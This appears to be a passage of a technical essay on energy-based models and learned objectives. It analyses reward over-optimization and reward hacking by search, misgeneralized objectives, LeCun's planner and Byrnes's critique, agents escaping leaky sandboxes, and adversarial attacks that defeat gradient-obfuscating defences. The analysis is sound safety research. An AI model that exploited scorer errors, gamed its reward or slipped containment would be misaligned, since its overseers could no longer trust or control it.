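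Now suppose engineers train a model to predict the reward at every second, and give its predictions to a built-in planner. The agent presses the button at second 0, and the lamp lights up for one second at second 10. A model that predicts a reward of 1 for the press and nothing for the light is wrong at both moments, so its total squared error is 2. A model that predicts the reward with the light has an error of 0. Training therefore selects the second model, even though the planner would press the button with either one. As Hubinger and colleagues put it, training selects for good predictions "even if a bad prediction would result in a good policy".

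This is an advantage, but it depends on the data including cases where the intended objective and other candidates predict different rewards. If the lamp hums whenever it is lit, a model that predicts reward from the hum also has an error of 0. Given a loudspeaker, a planner using that model might play a recording of the hum instead of lighting the lamp.

### Two energies that agree on the training data

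The same problem appears in the simplest energies. Consider

E₁(x, y) = ½(y − x)² and E₂(x, y) = ½(y − x²)².

If the training inputs are only 0 and 1, the two energies are identical during training: both equal ½y² at x = 0 and ½(y − 1)² at x = 1. They agree on every candidate, including the wrong ones, so no training method can distinguish between them using these inputs alone. At x = 2, the first has its minimum at y = 2 and the second at y = 4, and each assigns an energy of 2 to the other's answer.

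The search works perfectly in both cases. If people wanted y = x but training produced E₂, a longer or more careful search only brings the network closer to 4.

More data reduces the ambiguity but doesn't remove it. An example with input 2 and answer 2 rules out E₂, but not ½(y − x − x(x − 1)(x − 2))², which agrees with E₁ at x = 0, 1 and 2 but has its minimum at y = 9 when x = 3.

Training tends to favour simple energies among those that fit the data, and y = x is simpler than the alternatives here. Hubinger and colleagues are less hopeful about complicated goals. Many more unintended objectives than intended ones fit the data, so they expect that several unintended objectives will usually be simpler than the one people wanted.

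A feedforward network trained on the same inputs could also learn x² instead of x, so underdetermination occurs with or without search. Search may change how a mistake looks. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to reach doors or to reach red things. In a maze with blue doors and red furniture, an agent that had memorized good moves might wander around, while one with a working planner and the wrong objective would go efficiently to the furniture.

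If the objective is explicit, engineers can test whether it is the intended one before anyone uses the agent. For example, they can show it a blue door and a red chair and read off the scores. But someone has to think of trying a blue door, which is easy here only because the example is about colour.

### Judging the energy, or only its answer

Energy-based models have two main training methods, which differ in how directly they train the objective.

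Direct fitting puts the energy into the loss. Gladstone and colleagues instead train through the descent, using a loss that has no energy term and scores only the final candidate. The formula for a hidden objective has the same form, in that an outer process selects weights by the result of an inner search and never scores the quantity the search was lowering. The designers know where the energy is, which they wouldn't with a hidden objective, but they train it in much the same way.

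For example, suppose the right answer is 2 and the search always starts at 0 and takes two steps of size 0.5. These three energies all have a training loss of exactly zero.

| Energy | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 10 | Where the energy is lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (y − 2)² | 2 | 2 | 2 | At 2 |
| ½(y − 8/3)² | 1.33 | 2 | 2.66 | At 2.67 |
| −2y | 1 | 2 | 10 | Nowhere; it falls forever |

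Direct fitting does distinguish the three energies. Its loss for the answer 2 is the energy at 2 plus the logarithm of Z, the total that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The loss is 0.57 for the first energy and 1.14 for the second, and the gap is partly due to the first valley being narrower. For the third energy, the loss is infinite because Z is infinite.

Gladstone and colleagues argue that training through the descent shapes the energy into a bowl around the right answer. The table shows that this doesn't follow from the loss alone, and they use several training techniques to encourage it. They vary the number and size of the steps at random, which would rule out −2y, since three steps would take it to 3. They add noise to the steps, because otherwise the search mostly visits direct paths to the answer and the energy elsewhere stays poorly defined. They also store old candidates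 and resume the search from them, which gives the energy some training near its minimum.

The tests suggest that these additions matter a great deal. On the bracket-matching test, taking extra steps and keeping the lowest-energy candidate improved perplexity by 18.7 percent with the full method, but by only 0.19 percent when the step size didn't vary. Without noise in training, extra steps alone improved perplexity by 17.2 percent, and also choosing among candidates by energy gave 17.0 percent, so the choice added nothing. With noise, extra steps alone gave 7.2 percent, and the choice raised this to 18.7 percent. We would expect this if an energy ranks candidates well only in regions that training covered, but the evidence comes from one test with small models.

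Direct fitting has a weaker form of the same limitation. Its loss covers all possible wrong answers, but a program has to search for them, and a short search finds only some. If the search never reaches a wrong answer with low energy during training, that answer's energy stays low.

### Objectives that suit a weak search

Training through the descent can also fit the objective to the limits of the search. For example, a chess program might search three moves ahead using an objective that training shapes only by whether the program wins. "Checkmate the opponent" is the intended objective, but almost every three-move plan scores the same on it. "Capture valuable pieces" separates good plans from bad ones and wins more games, so training would favour it. With the same objective and a longer search, the program might find a forced checkmate but reject it because it requires sacrificing its queen.

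Hubinger and colleagues call this kind of substitution pre-computation. Training finds useful stand-ins for the real goal in advance, so the search doesn't have to. They compare this to evolution, which made humans dislike pain directly. A child who cared only about spreading its genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers its chance of reproducing twenty years later.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" also describes systems that behave well only because their search is poor, under the name suboptimality alignment. An example is the energy with two valleys, a shallow one at 1 and a deep one at −2. Suppose the right answer is 1 and the search always starts at 0.5. It settles at 1 every time, and the training loss is zero. If an engineer later improves the search by starting it from several points and keeping the result with the lowest energy, the network begins to answer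 −2.

Built-in search makes this failure easy to cause, because the numbers of steps and starting points are settings that anyone can change. It also makes the failure easier to catch, because an engineer can run a stronger search on the training data and see whether the answers get worse. This is much harder when the search is hidden in the weights.

### Whether a second search could form inside the energy

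The other premise was that built-in search lowers the benefit of hidden search. Hubinger and colleagues' toy model of learned search doesn't quite support this as it stands. In that model, a learned search supplies x bits of optimization on each run, and training selects the x that maximizes the total optimization applied to each situation. If the designers build in b more bits of search, every total rises by b, so the best x doesn't change.

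The premise does hold if each situation needs a limited amount of optimization and any more is useless. In the earlier case with 10,000 bits and 200 situations, tuning the responses directly gives 50 bits per situation, and learned search can raise this to 100. If each situation needs 100 bits, training has to produce a search. If built-in search already supplies 60, direct tuning can cover the other 40, and a learned search brings no benefit. Whether the premise holds therefore depends largely on whether the task has a ceiling and how close the network is to it. A network soon reaches the ceiling in tic-tac-toe, but today's models can probably still gain from almost any additional ability when predicting text.

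The built-in search also has to be one "that is relevant for the task", in the words of Hubinger and colleagues, who give the example of a hard-coded tree search. An Energy-Based Transformer searches over the next token. If the text is a record of a chess game, that search can go from one candidate move to another, but it doesn't look ahead on the board. The energy network has to predict whether a strong player would make the candidate move, and looking ahead would help with that prediction. A hidden search inside the energy network could therefore still be useful.

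Searching in a loop might make it easier for a network to learn an optimizer of its own, since storing intermediate results favours learned optimization and the loop carries information from each step to the next. The Energy-Based Transformer carries over only the candidate output, but a design like *OpenEBFM* would carry over a whole hidden state if it took several steps.

This makes the first premise weaker for a general language model than for a game-playing program, where the designers know what kind of search the task needs. It does not show that large energy networks contain a second search.

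### LeCun's planner

The best-known proposal for a machine with a built-in objective trains its learned part more directly. LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, describes an agent that plans by minimizing a cost. Each decision goes as follows:

1. A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
2. An actor module proposes a sequence of actions.
3. A world model predicts the states that those actions would lead to.
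4. A cost module gives each predicted state a cost, and the agent adds these up.
5. The actor changes the actions to lower the total, for example by following its slope, and goes back to step 3.
6. When the total is low enough, the agent carries out the first action or first few actions, looks at the result, and plans again.

The cost of a state s has two parts:

C(s) = Σ u_i IC_i(s) + Σ v_j TC_j(s).

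The IC terms are the intrinsic cost, which people build in and the agent can't change. They measure things like an empty battery, dangerous heat or pressure on the robot's body. The TC terms are the critic, a trained module that predicts future intrinsic cost so the agent doesn't have to simulate everything far ahead. A separate module, the configurator, sets the weights u and v for each task.

When Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) previewed the design in February of that year, how to train the critic was still open. LeCun's paper in June gave a simple method. The agent stores each state along with its intrinsic cost. The critic then looks at an old state s_τ and learns to predict the intrinsic cost at a later time, by minimizing

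‖IC(s_(τ+δ)) − TC(s_τ)‖².

Training the critic to match a measured cost is much closer to what Hubinger and colleagues had in mind than training through the descent. The loss compares the critic's output with that cost, so a critic that leads to good actions for the wrong reasons can still have a high loss.

LeCun begins his case for control by claiming that specifying an objective is easier than programming behaviour, and more robust because an agent with an objective can adapt when conditions change. He argues that the intrinsic cost must stay fixed to prevent "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors". Because the agent predicts the results of its actions before it acts, it can reject a dangerous plan without trying it.

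A fixed intrinsic cost can also correct the critic. Suppose a robot learns in a building where every charging point has a green light, and its critic comes to predict a full battery near green lights. If the robot then moves to a building where green lights mark the exits, it goes to the exits to charge. Its battery stays low and the intrinsic cost stays high, so further training can correct the critic's prediction. The red-door agent gets no such correction if nobody measures the reward after training. Further training fixes only the critic's errors in predicting the intrinsic cost, so if that cost is itself wrong, the critic still learns to predict it accurately.

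Fixing a cost term also isn't enough if its weight can change. Suppose a robot can take a short path with a travel cost of 2 and a danger cost of 3, or a long one with a travel cost of 6 and no danger. If the weight on danger is 2, the short path costs 8 and the robot takes the long one. If the configurator lowers the weight to 1, the short path costs 5 and the robot takes it, even though the danger term hasn't changed. LeCun warns that complex adjustments to the intrinsic cost could make the basic drives, including any safety guardrails, hard to control. He prefers to adjust only the weights, but in this example that is enough to make the robot choose the dangerous path. He also calls the configurator the most mysterious part of the design and leaves open how it would learn to break a task into subgoals.

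### Byrnes's reply

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, replied that nobody knows what to put in the intrinsic cost. Some of the drives on LeCun's list may even make a system harder to control. A robot that minimizes hunger, meaning a low battery, has a reason to prevent people from leaving it uncharged, and it might do so by persuading them or by charging itself without asking. Curiosity and the avoidance of pain raise similar problems.

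LeCun's list also includes social drives meant to make the agent kind, such as taking pleasure in people's joy and finding their pain unpleasant. A robot has no sensor that measures people's joy the way one measures its battery level.

Byrnes tries to fill in the missing step, though he says it may not be what LeCun intended. People could watch video from the robot and rate each frame from 1 to 10 on questions such as whether nearby humans are joyful, whether one is in pain, and whether one is praising the robot. A network would learn to predict a weighted average of the ratings. Engineers would then freeze this network and put it into the intrinsic cost.

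The intrinsic cost would still be immutable in the sense that the agent couldn't retrain it. But it would contain a learned objective instead of one written by people, so it would be underdetermined as other learned objectives are, and freezing it would also preserve its errors.

Two learned parts would then have to generalize. The frozen network would have to rate scenes unlike any in the rated videos, and the critic would have to predict costs for plans unlike any the agent had seen carried out. An agent able to invent new technology could consider very unfamiliar plans. Byrnes adds that the planner makes the problem worse because, in searching for low costs, it will tend to find cases where either part is wrong.

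Even if the network predicted the ratings perfectly, the ratings could be the wrong objective. Byrnes imagines an agent that straps people into beds and keeps them on heroin so that they praise it constantly. This scene would score well on the rating questions because it contains company, praise and joy, and no pain. This is an outer alignment failure, so training the network to match the ratings more accurately would not prevent it.

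Most people have some drive towards kindness, so some mechanism in the brain must produce it, and Byrnes doesn't claim that the problem is insoluble. He objects that LeCun's design depends on such a mechanism but the paper gives it only a few sentence fragments. He thinks the motives of a potentially very capable machine deserve more than that, even in a vision paper, which may treat everything briefly.

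### Leventov's proposed repair

Leventov (2023), in *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, suggests some changes to LeCun's design, whose world model is called H-JEPA. The most concrete is an "Altruism Controller", a module that would record how much social costs and self-interested costs, such as power and resources, usually contribute to different kinds of plan. For example, saving energy should matter most when a robot works out how to move its arm, but people's happiness should matter most when it plans a whole day. If self-interested costs had an unusually large influence on a plan, or the situation was completely new, the controller would make the agent think again at a higher level or reconfigure the actor.

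Suppose social costs normally account for 70 percent of what decides a daily plan. A plan where they account for 20 percent would set off the alarm, and this could catch a robot that had begun to give its owners too little weight relative to its battery. But the controller would calculate these percentages from the same social score that Byrnes worries about, so it could not detect that the robot has the wrong idea of kindness. In the heroin example, the plan scores extremely well on the social terms, so the balance looks excellent.

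As a separate answer to that problem, Leventov suggests that the critic could contain many modules that judge whether the agent's plans follow good practice in ethics, the theory of knowledge, psychology and other disciplines. He sees serious difficulties with this, because people don't agree on the disciplines themselves, the work would require a huge research project, and he isn't sure that a network could learn such abstract standards from examples. He also admits that the Altruism Controller could fail or that the robot could tamper with it, though he points out that other practical approaches to alignment offer no proof of safety either.

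In a comment, Byrnes granted the point about disagreement for the sake of argument. Even if only one person's opinion counted, and she was sure she could recognize a well-reasoned plan, Byrnes "would have no idea what code to write". Leventov responded with another post, which proposes training the agent on the outputs of an "exemplary actor" based on a language model. That would at least give the engineers training data, but it would also bring back the question of which objective the agent learns from the language model's examples, and whether those examples are good.

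### LeCun's position in late 2026

LeCun, who now chairs his own company, AMI Labs, hasn't become more worried. In *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, a Fortune interview published on 1 October, Forlini (2026) asked him about recent incidents in which AI agents broke into other organizations' computers, including the July attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun called such incidents "totally preventable" and blamed poor oversight and system design. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said, but the sandboxes meant to contain them were "leaky and horribly designed".

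He made the same argument in Seoul on 12 October. According to 金融界's *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026), he said that better system architecture and safety engineering can control the risks. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports him saying that developing AI with proper safety standards is safer than building jets. He also expects AI to improve gradually across many fields, which rules out a machine suddenly becoming powerful enough to dominate people.

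If LeCun is right that the agents did what people asked, the incidents count against giving machines an objective and letting them optimize it. They suggest that the request left out something important, and a planner that pursued the same request more effectively would need guardrails to cover what was missing. LeCun proposes such guardrails and better containment. Containment at least doesn't require anyone to write down human values, because a sandbox holds an agent whatever its objective, as long as the agent can't find a way out.

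In the interview *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun expects that people will stay in charge of AI systems, even those that solve problems better than people do, and will keep telling them what to work on. Byrnes could accept this and still ask how the instruction becomes a cost function.

The comparison with jets is stronger if designers can find mistakes in an objective the way engineers find faults in an engine, by testing, repairing and testing again. LeCun believes progress will be gradual, which would give designers time to do this. But a jet engineer knows what a failure looks like. Someone testing E₁ and E₂ on inputs 0 and 1 would see perfect results from both. To find the difference, they would have to try another input and already know which answer was right.

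## When search exploits errors in the learned objective

A search returns the highest-scoring answer rather than a typical one, and that answer may score highest because it is good or because its score is too high. A learned objective that scores almost every answer correctly can therefore still lead the search to a bad one.

### How a rare error becomes a likely answer

Suppose a question has 201 possible answers. Two hundred of them have true qualities of 1 through 200 and scores equal to those qualities. The remaining answer is terrible, with a true quality of 0, but its score is 201. Someone who checked the score of one random answer would find this error only about 0.5 percent of the time.

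Now suppose a program draws n different answers at random and returns the one with the highest score. It returns the terrible answer whenever the draw includes it, which happens with probability n/201. The average true quality of the returned answer is n(201 − n)/(n + 1).

| Candidates drawn | Chance of the terrible answer | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 101 | 100 |
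| 10 | 5% | 184 | 174 |
| 13 | 6.5% | 188 | 175 |
| 50 | 25% | 198 | 148 |
| 100 | 50% | 200 | 100 |
| 201 | 100% | 201 | 0 |

In the table, the score rises with the number of candidates, but true quality peaks at 13. The highest-scoring of 100 answers is no better on average than a single random answer. This is over-optimization, which means searching so hard against an imperfect score that true quality falls while the score improves. The peak comes earlier if the error is more harmful. If the terrible answer had a true quality of −1,000, it would come at 5 candidates.

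A language model can also produce the same answer twice, which slows the effect. With repeats allowed, 100 draws include the terrible answer about 39 percent of the time, and 1,000 draws include it 99 percent.

### Sampling, extra steps and gradients

Sampling can exploit a scoring error only if the model generates an answer that the error affects. If a model gives a certain bad answer once in a million attempts, the highest-scoring of 100 samples will almost never be that answer, however high it would score.

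Running more steps continues one search from where it stopped. With small steps and no noise, the search can't cross a ridge in the energy, so it never reaches errors in other valleys. More steps can still make the answer worse if the energy keeps decreasing past the right answer, as with the energy −2y in the previous section.

Following a gradient can reach errors that sampling would practically never find. Suppose a candidate consists of 1,000 numbers, and moving any one of them by 0.1 raises or lowers the score by 0.001, depending on the direction, without changing true quality. If we move every number by 0.1 in a random direction, most of these errors cancel, and the score typically changes by about 0.03. But the gradient gives the direction that raises the score for each number, and moving each number by 0.1 in that direction raises the score by 1. Only one of the 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations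 of directions does this.

An Energy-Based Transformer can search in all three ways, so it could meet errors in all of them.

### Measuring over-optimization

Measuring over-optimization requires knowing the true quality of many answers, and human judgements are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used its scores to label the better answer in each of 100,000 pairs, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. Finally, they optimized a language model's answers against a small reward model and treated the large model's scores as the answers' true quality.

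They optimized in two ways. Best-of-n draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score, and reinforcement learning changes the language model's weights. Either way, true quality first rose and then fell. For best-of-n, the gain over the original model followed

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the optimization has moved the distribution of answers from the original one. For best-of-n, this divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so it grows very slowly. If α were 1 and β were 0.2, for example, quality would peak at d = 2.5, or about 1,400 samples, but it would take about 200 billion samples to lose the whole gain. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, then tested it on up to 60,000.

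Larger reward models and more training data made over-optimization less severe. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models were barely better than chance. The size of the language model mattered less than one might expect. A model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its quality peaked at almost the same distance.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in those data, for instance, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores after the extra length stops helping. Random noise in the score doesn't explain the fall. If the score is true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, answers with higher scores are still better on average. When the two have equal variance, average quality rises by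 half as much as the score.

### When more samples stop helping

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, proved a limit on how far the result of best-of-N can fall short of a good alternative. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the shortfall is at most about

C/N + √(N · ε²).

C is large if the model rarely produces answers as good as those of the alternative, and ε² is the reward model's average squared error on the model's own answers. As N grows, the first term falls because a larger draw is more likely to contain a good answer, and the second rises because it is also more likely to contain a badly overrated one. The N that balances them grows as (C/ε)^(2/3), so cutting ε to an eighth allows about four times as many samples. They also proved that the loss grows like the second term in some cases, though not in all.

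In their experiments, the result depended heavily on the reward model. They drew 8,192 answers to each question from Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, and compared the accuracy of the chosen answers with the model's ordinary accuracy. On grade-school mathematics, choosing with the weakest reward model lowered accuracy by 5.6 percent. Three others raised it by 4.1, 12.1 and 13.1 percent. On harder mathematics, even the weakest gave a small gain, but within the margin of error.

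The drops can be much larger. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) used the same weak reward model to choose among answers from a different language model. On grade-school mathematics, accuracy peaked at 79.3 percent and fell to 71.5 percent at 512 samples. On a set of difficult reasoning problems, it fell from 17.3 to 1.7 percent.

Quality doesn't always rise and then fall as search increases. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) lists three other patterns: quality may improve throughout, get worse from the start, or fall first and then improve. The paper argues that the curve turns at most once, which would make the best number of samples easy to find, but this holds only if true quality depends on the score in a fairly simple way. Suppose the good answers are those that score between the 60th and 80th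 percentiles or in the top 0.1 percent. Best-of-n then returns a good answer 20 percent of the time with one sample, 30 percent with three, 3 percent with twenty and 63 percent with a thousand, so an engineer who stopped at the first peak would miss the much higher rate at a thousand samples.

How far a search can usefully go also depends on how much comparison data people collected. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) analyses a simple model in which the qualities of different answers are independent and normally distributed. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers and give no information about the rest. Even a perfect search can therefore do no better than the best of those 2M answers, which is at most about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above average. This limit is 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000, so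 500 times as much data raises it by only 1.4.

They then repeated the experiment of Gao and colleagues with a 70-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. The highest true quality that best-of-n reached grew roughly with √log M, as predicted. A log M curve fitted almost as well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slow growth.

More search can't lower average quality if every answer's score equals its expected quality given the data. The average quality of the answers the search returns then equals their average score, so a higher score is better on average. Average quality can fall only if the score overestimates the quality of some answers that the search reaches.

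### Putting the generator and the verifier in one model

Gladstone and colleagues claim that combining the generator and the verifier in one network resolves the adversarial dynamic between them. When the two are separate, the generator can produce answers unlike any the verifier was trained on. An Energy-Based Transformer generates answers by following the slope of its energy function downward. If this descent ends at a wrong answer with low energy, the training loss is high, and training changes the energy function so that the same descent ends at a better answer.

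This advantage applies only to the kind of search that training performs. Training never draws ten candidates and keeps the one with the lowest energy, so the loss doesn't directly penalize a wrongly low energy that only this wider search would find. Gladstone and colleagues compare their method to a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce samples that another misclassifies as real data. In their method, one network fills both roles, but the search still moves towards whatever that network assigns the lowest energy.

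Part of their evidence is the growing benefit of choosing among five candidates on the bracket-matching test. They also compared the best of ten candidates with the best of two on ordinary text. Early in training, the extra candidates helped little and sometimes made the result worse, probably because the model had found a bad candidate with a low energy. With more training, the advantage of ten candidates over two grew.

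These results show that the energy improves with training, but not that combining the two roles is the reason. Gao and colleagues found that separate reward models also become harder to exploit with more data. A fairer test would compare the combined model with a separate generator and verifier trained with the same data and computation, and measure how many candidates each system can choose from before quality falls. It would also need far more than ten candidates, since Yu and colleagues used up to 512 and Huang and colleagues up to 8,192.

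The training techniques may matter more than the combination. The table shows the percentage by which extra computation at inference reduced perplexity on the bracket-matching test when Gladstone and colleagues left out one technique at a time. A negative number in the first two columns means that perplexity rose, and the last column is the difference between the first two.

| Training method | Extra steps | Extra steps, then choice by energy | Added by the choice |
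|---|---|---|---|
| Without random step sizes | −1.47 | 0.19 | 1.66 |
| Without a random number of steps | 0.00 | 9.65 | 9.65 |
| Without noise | 17.2 | 17.0 | −0.2 |
| Without stored candidates | 14.8 | 17.8 | 3.0 |
| With every technique | 7.19 | 18.7 | 11.5 |

All five models combine the generator and the verifier, yet extra steps made the first model worse and didn't help the second. So combining them isn't enough to make a longer search safe. Noise in training helps only when the model then chooses among candidates, so an engineer who plans to run one long search might reasonably prefer to train without noise.

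### What perplexity can show

Perplexity is useful here because it depends on the real next token, which the search can't change. If the energy falls while perplexity rises, the search is lowering the energy by moving away from the right answer, as happened in the doubling network with w ≈ 2.286. A rise in perplexity alone is less informative, since the steps may have been too large and overshot the minimum.

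Perplexity can improve even when the search exploits errors in the learned objective, because perplexity averages over tokens. Suppose a model gives the right token a probability of 0.1 at each of 1,000 places, so its perplexity is 10. A longer search raises this probability to 0.11 at 999 of them, but at the last it finds a point where the learned objective is wrongly low, and the probability drops to one in a million. Perplexity still improves by 8 percent, to about 9.2, even if the token that got worse was the dose in a medical instruction.

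Perplexity also improves when a model predicts recorded text better, whether or not the text is true or helpful. Gladstone and colleagues mostly measured perplexity because their small models scored too low on many of the tests for accuracy to be informative. To look for exploited errors, researchers would need to plot the energy against a separate measure of quality as the search gets longer, and examine the worst cases as well as the average.

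### Plans that work only in the model

A planner that searches over actions, using a learned world model to predict their results, can exploit errors in the predictions as well as in the objective. Suppose a robot has learned a map of a building that is accurate except that it shows a doorway where there is a glass wall. The real route to the charging point takes 12 moves, and the route through the "doorway" takes 4. A robot that wandered at random would rarely reach the glass, but a planner that minimizes the number of moves goes there every time because the error makes that route look shortest.

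Longer plans give search more opportunities to exploit errors in the learned objective. With four possible actions at each of ten steps, there are more than a million plans, and one wrong prediction anywhere in a plan can make it look better than all the others. Byrnes describes an instance of this effect when he worries that the planner in LeCun's design will tend to find the cases where a learned part is wrong. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy reach a similar conclusion in a theoretical study of agents that judge plans only by their outcomes. As Aouad and colleagues summarize it, such an agent does catastrophically badly with high probability when the space of outcomes is large.

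Planning again after every move, as LeCun proposes, helps only if the robot also corrects its map. Otherwise it bumps into the glass, sees that it hasn't moved, and makes the same plan again. If the map had left out a staircase, the robot might fall and be unable to try again.

Gladstone and colleagues suggest that an Energy-Based Transformer could serve as a world model and planner at once. The search would keep the past fixed and adjust both the actions and the predicted future until the energy was low. They haven't built this, and it could fail even if the model had learned the world perfectly. For example, suppose an action a always produces the state s = a, the goal is s = 10, and effort costs a². A planner that computes s from a minimizes (a − 10)² + a² and chooses a = 5. If the search can adjust s as well, it minimizes

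(s − a)² + (s − 10)² + a²,

which is lowest at a = 3.33 and s = 6.67. The plan predicts a state of 6.67, but the action will produce only 3.33. The search has accepted an unrealistic prediction because it brings the goal closer. Giving the first term a much larger weight would reduce the problem, at the cost of a steeper energy that needs smaller steps.

### Ways to limit the damage

The simplest remedy is to stop the search early. Khalaf and colleagues offer a method for finding the best number of samples, but it needs examples whose true quality is known. Huang and colleagues warn that the point where quality starts to fall may be impossible to know in practice, especially for individual questions. A cautious rule for a search that runs in steps is to use no more steps than were used in training, but this gives up the benefit of searching longer on hard problems.

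Noise can help at inference as well as in training. A program can choose among candidates partly at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ × score). Khalaf and colleagues discuss this method as soft best-of-n. In the example with 201 answers, if the program draws 100 candidates and λ is 0.1, the chance of returning the terrible answer falls from 50 percent to about 9 percent, and average quality rises from 100 to about 173. This works because the terrible answer scores only slightly higher than the best ordinary ones. If it scored 300 instead of 201, the program would still return it almost every time it was drawn.

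A penalty for leaving the training data deals with large errors better. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. It predicts badly on unusual ones, so they subtracted its error from the reward:

adjusted score = reward − λ × prediction error.

On grade-school mathematics, accuracy with the adjusted score peaked at 82.6 percent and was still 81.1 percent at 512 samples. On the difficult reasoning problems, it fell from 18.5 to 11.0 percent. Ignoring the reward and choosing the answer with the smallest prediction error worked better there, with accuracy falling only from 22.9 to 22.1 percent. This method also beat using the reward alone on all three tests, which reflects the weakness of the reward model as much as the strength of the penalty.

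The penalty comes from a learned network, so it has errors of its own. Yu and colleagues tested it only on sampled answers. A gradient search could look for high-reward candidates that happen to have a small prediction error, and would be much better than sampling at finding them.

Huang and colleagues limit how much the search can raise any answer's probability. In best-of-N, a rare answer with the top score becomes up to N times as likely. Their method also favors high-scoring answers, but it caps this factor at a value that doesn't grow with N. With a cap of 13, the terrible answer in the example would appear at most 6.5 percent of the time, however many candidates the program examined. In their tests on grade-school mathematics, this turned the 5.6 percent loss with the weakest reward model into a gain of 0.9 percent. With the strongest reward model, the gain was 12.4 percent, slightly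 less than the 13.1 percent from ordinary best-of-N. Many of the differences across their tests were not statistically significant.

Some penalties of this kind don't help. Gao and colleagues added a KL divergence penalty during reinforcement learning and found that it had the same effect on true quality as stopping training early. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

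An ensemble uses several scorers and accepts an answer only if they agree. If two scorers each overrated one of the 201 answers at random, they would overrate the same one only once in 201 cases, and taking the lower score would prevent the error in the rest. But scorers trained on the same data tend to share their mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues, cited by Aouad and colleagues, conclude in the title of their study that reward model ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". An ensemble of world models has the same weakness, because all of them will omit the glass wall if no robot has ever touched it.

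### What a feedforward network inherits

A feedforward network trained on the same data can learn the same mistakes, but it doesn't search for them when it runs. If it learned to produce the 201 answers equally often, it would give the terrible one 0.5 percent of the time, however much computation was available. But its average quality would be only 100, while a search over ten candidates reaches 174, so a short search can be well worth its risk.

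The advantage disappears if developers optimize the feedforward network against a learned score during training. In the reinforcement learning experiments of Gao and colleagues, the trained network answered without searching over scores, but the quality of its answers had fallen because training had exploited the reward model. Removing the separate reward model doesn't prevent this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studies methods that train a language model directly on people's preferences, and finds that the formula for reinforcement learning also describes how these models improve and then get worse.

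Errors exploited in training are probably easier to catch than errors exploited by search at inference. Training changes one set of weights for all inputs, so it mostly exploits errors that recur, such as a preference for long answers, and testers will see those repeatedly. A search at inference can exploit an error that exists for only one input. A system that passed its tests when searching over 10 candidates may also behave quite differently when a customer runs it with 1,000.

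## How to test the robustness of a network that iterates

A search may find an error in a learned objective by chance, but an attacker can also look for one deliberately by altering the input. Researchers test how well an image classifier withstands such attacks by attacking it themselves, so a weak attack can make the classifier seem more robust than it is. Attacks designed for feedforward networks often fail against networks that iterate, even when a better attack would succeed.

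### The standard attack

Most of the tests described here use CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. Each photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers from 0 to 255. The attacker knows the network's weights and may change each number by up to 8, which people barely notice. The usual method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats four steps:

1. Run the network on the image and compute the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low probability.
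2. Compute the slope of the loss with respect to every number in the image.
3. Move each number by a fixed amount, often 2, in the direction that raises the loss.
4. If a number is now more than 8 away from its original value, move it back to that limit.

An attack that repeatedly alters images to increase an ordinary classifier's error can bring its accuracy down to zero in ten steps. The most successful defence, adversarial training, runs this attack during training and teaches the network to classify the altered images correctly.

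A network's robust accuracy is the share of images it still classifies correctly under attack. Any measured value is an upper limit, because a stronger attack might fool the network on more images.

### How iteration can hide a weakness

Suppose a program takes a number as input and moves it downhill, in steps of size 0.2, on the energy with valleys at −2 and 1 and a ridge at 0. The program answers "positive" or "negative" depending on where the number ends up. An input of 0.1 ends at 1, and an input of −0.1 ends at −2. An attacker who can change the input by 0.2 can therefore change the answer.

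PGD may not find this attack, because nearly all inputs on the same side of the ridge end in the same place. When the input is 0.1, a tiny change to it moves the final number after 20 steps by only about 0.0002 times as much. After 150 steps, this slope is below 10⁻⁵⁵, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero. PGD then has no direction to follow, so the program looks robust.

A defence relies on gradient obfuscation when it looks strong only because the attacker's gradients are wrong or missing. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences from one machine learning conference and found that seven relied on it. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

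One of their methods, backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), is to run the defence normally but leave it out when computing the slope. In the example, the attacker sees that a lower final number would be closer to "negative", so they lower the input, and it soon crosses the ridge. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA against PixelDefend, which cleans an image with a long computation before classifying it. PixelDefend's designers had reported a robust accuracy of 46 percent, and BPDA reduced it to 9 percent.

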